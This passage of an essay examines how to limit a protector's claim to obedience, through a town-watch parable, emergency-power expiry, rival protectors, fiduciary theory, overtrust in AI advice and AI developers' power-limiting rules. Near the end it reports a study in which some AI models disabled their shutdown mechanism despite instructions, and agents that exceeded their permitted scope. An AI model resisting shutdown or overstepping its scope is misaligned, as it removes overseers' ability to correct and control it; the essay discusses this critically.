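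Governments answered part of Orford's question by naming four crimes, a far tighter definition than the bey got. But defining the danger doesn't settle what the protector may do about it. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya and set no end date. NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that the alliance had exceeded its mandate. The Council ended the authorisation that October.

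Because any permanent member of the Council can veto a resolution, one member that wanted the war to continue could have blocked a resolution to stop it. An end date would have let one member that wanted the war to stop block the renewal of its authorization. The town can do the same by having its own meeting define a raid and letting the curfew lapse every six months unless the meeting votes to keep it. The Watch would then have to show that the danger continues, instead of residents having to prove that it has gone.

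This has a drawback when the danger is real. Raiders who know when the order lapses could wait until then, and a quarrel about something else might hold up the vote. The definition might also leave out a new threat, such as someone poisoning the well. The Watch could be allowed to act on such a threat for a few days while the meeting decided whether to extend the definition.

An expiry date forces a review of emergency powers, but its main weakness is that renewal becomes routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979, and they benefit from the powers they renew. France leaves longer extensions to parliament, but parliament extended the state of emergency six times after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Just before it ended in 2017, parliament put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

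### The other guards go out of business

A protector can lose all its rivals even without a guard ban. Suppose a night patrol costs 200 coins a year however many households it guards. If the Watch and the company across the river guard 50 households each, every household pays 4 coins. If 40 households then move to the Watch, the other company's remaining ten have to pay 20 coins each, and they will probably leave too. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the residents have no one else to hire if the Watch raises its price.

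The remedy is to let residents leave and make sure they have somewhere to go. For two coins a household, the town could keep the second company in existence. Residents would still need one curfew, but the town meeting could set the hours and let both companies patrol.

Having another protector available can help even when the choice is poor. In 1895 three Tswana rulers from what is now Botswana travelled to London because the British government planned to hand their lands to Cecil Rhodes's company. They persuaded the government to keep them under the Crown. They had to give up land for a railway, accept a tax and remain under colonial rule, but they avoided Rhodes, whom they feared more. They could hardly have done so if he had been the only protector available.

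Hobbes would say that two armed companies are likely to start a civil war, and he would sometimes be right. The town could reduce the risk by giving each company its own streets and making both answer to the same court. It would still have to pay two sets of officers, and there would be some confusion at the boundary.

Two companies are also less of a safeguard if they share a weakness. If both get their warnings from the same ferryman, both will be surprised when he is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* makes the same point about checks on automated systems, since checks that share their errors add much less than they seem to. A town that bought two security systems built on the same AI model might in effect still depend on a single protector.

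Exit has another drawback, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. If the editor and her friends move to the other company, the captain may find it easier to ignore those who stay. So residents also need a way to complain without leaving, which is one more reason to reject the gag.

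These ways of growing reinforce one another. Residents who are out of practice are worse at evaluating the Watch, so they can't easily tell whether the danger has passed or whether another company would do better. Sahoo built a computer model of a similar spiral in governments that hand decisions to advanced AI. In the model, people lose the ability to recover control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't a reliable forecast. His main point, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a safeguard that only skilled people can operate fails when they lose their skill. He would therefore protect the budget for keeping them skilled and reserve some decisions for people even when that is slower.

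### Protection as an office

Practice, evaluation, expiry dates and rivals all limit a protector's claim to deference, but they still allow the protector to make it. A more ambitious approach is to deny that protecting people well entitles anyone to more deference.

A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has wide powers over it, but holds them only to serve the child. If she invests it brilliantly, she has done her job, but she hasn't earned the right to choose the child's school. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), the legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent argues that the state is likewise a fiduciary, someone who holds power over other people's affairs and must use it loyally on their behalf. As Rost summarises the theory, the people need not have chosen their fiduciary, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable.

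This reverses Schmitt's motto, because the duty created by protection falls first on the protector. The Watch may give orders only as part of its office, and an order that serves the Watch itself lies outside that office, no matter how many raids the Watch has stopped. This rules out the gag and a levy for the captain's house. The curfew and a fair levy for the wall can be legitimate.

The theory has two difficulties. A trustee who decides what is good for people can be as overbearing as any other ruler, and those people may have no way to remove the trustee. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under the rule of the victors as "a sacred trust of civilisation", on the ground that their peoples couldn't yet stand by themselves. The governing powers had to report to the League every year, but the people they governed couldn't dismiss them.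 A trust for adults therefore has to follow their own view of their interests, and they must be able to end it in practice.

The other difficulty is enforcement. A court can remove a trustee who steals from a child because it is stronger than she is and can read her accounts, but the Watch may be the strongest force in town. Rost finds fiduciary theory the framework most favorable to a limited AI role in government, but adds that it depends on people's ability to oversee and revoke that role, which a very capable system would threaten. So the theory explains well what the Watch owes, but the residents still need practice, evaluators and rivals to hold the Watch to it.

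### Advice that works like an order

The town could also limit the Watch to giving advice, as the electricity board could limit Gridwatch to proposing changes. The Watch would recommend a curfew, and an elected official would decide whether to order one. The Watch could then become more accurate without gaining any right to be obeyed, though on some nights there would be no time to wait for the official's decision.

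But people may treat advice as an order. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a drone-warfare game in which they had to remember whether a place contained enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. It told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent.

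They hadn't stopped thinking altogether, because their accuracy stayed above the level of about 46 percent it would have fallen to if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often. But they would have done much better by ignoring the robot. They never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. Those who thought the robot more intelligent followed it more.

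One common safeguard is to have people decide before they hear the advice. Sánchez suggests that doctors do this and then check any disagreement. The people in the drone game committed to an answer before the robot spoke, but usually gave it up. They had no way to check, since they couldn't look again at the symbols that marked enemies and civilians. An official who has to approve the Watch's curfews therefore needs her own scouts, or at least time to question the Watch's.

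People don't defer to machines about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, people with a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. Their written reasons may differ from what moved them, but people may be readier to defer on whether a target is an enemy than on whether it is right to kill him. If so, a protector could win more deference by presenting moral questions as factual ones. The captain might say that the newspaper is "unsafe", when the real question is whether a free newspaper is worth a little more danger.

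### Developers' rules for their own systems

Some AI developers have written limits on power into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, to refuse power it shouldn't have, and to cooperate with people who oversee its power or take it back. A similar document from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the Model Spec, which tells the company's models to stay within the scope of action people have agreed to and not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

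These rules fit the idea of protection as an office, because they treat power as something people lend the system for a purpose. But they deal mainly with a system that takes power, and most of the growth described above doesn't require the system to take any. Gridwatch could follow every rule while the board's engineers forgot how to run the grid and the competing companies closed.

Anthropic's constitution addresses part of this by letting people rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. This rule is sensible for one person but works less well for a town, because each engineer might reasonably be happy to let Gridwatch do the tedious checks, and the town would end up with nobody who could do them. Keeping enough skilled people is a decision for the town, and a system guided only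 by what each user wants won't make it.

Evidence on whether AI systems keep to such limits is mixed at best. Both developers admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, and Anthropic says people must be able to correct Claude partly because its training is imperfect. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models simple tasks in a setting where they might be shut down before finishing. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism even when instructed not to interfere with it, in some cases up to 97 percent of the time. They may have been trying to finish the task rather than gain power, and later models may do better. But in 2026, outside a laboratory exercise, agents also went beyond the scope their developers had given them.

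These failures show that writing a rule down isn't enough. We can't tell from them how often the rules succeed, because a system that declines to take power usually leaves nothing to notice. Short tests are also weak evidence of how a system would behave after ten years of running a town's electricity, with everyone used to obeying it.

The developer can also rewrite its own rules, so residents depend on the developer to keep them. The subjects Olson describes depended in the same way on an autocrat who could overrule his judges. The electricity board could write the same limits into its contract with Gridwatch's developer, so that changing them would require the board's consent.
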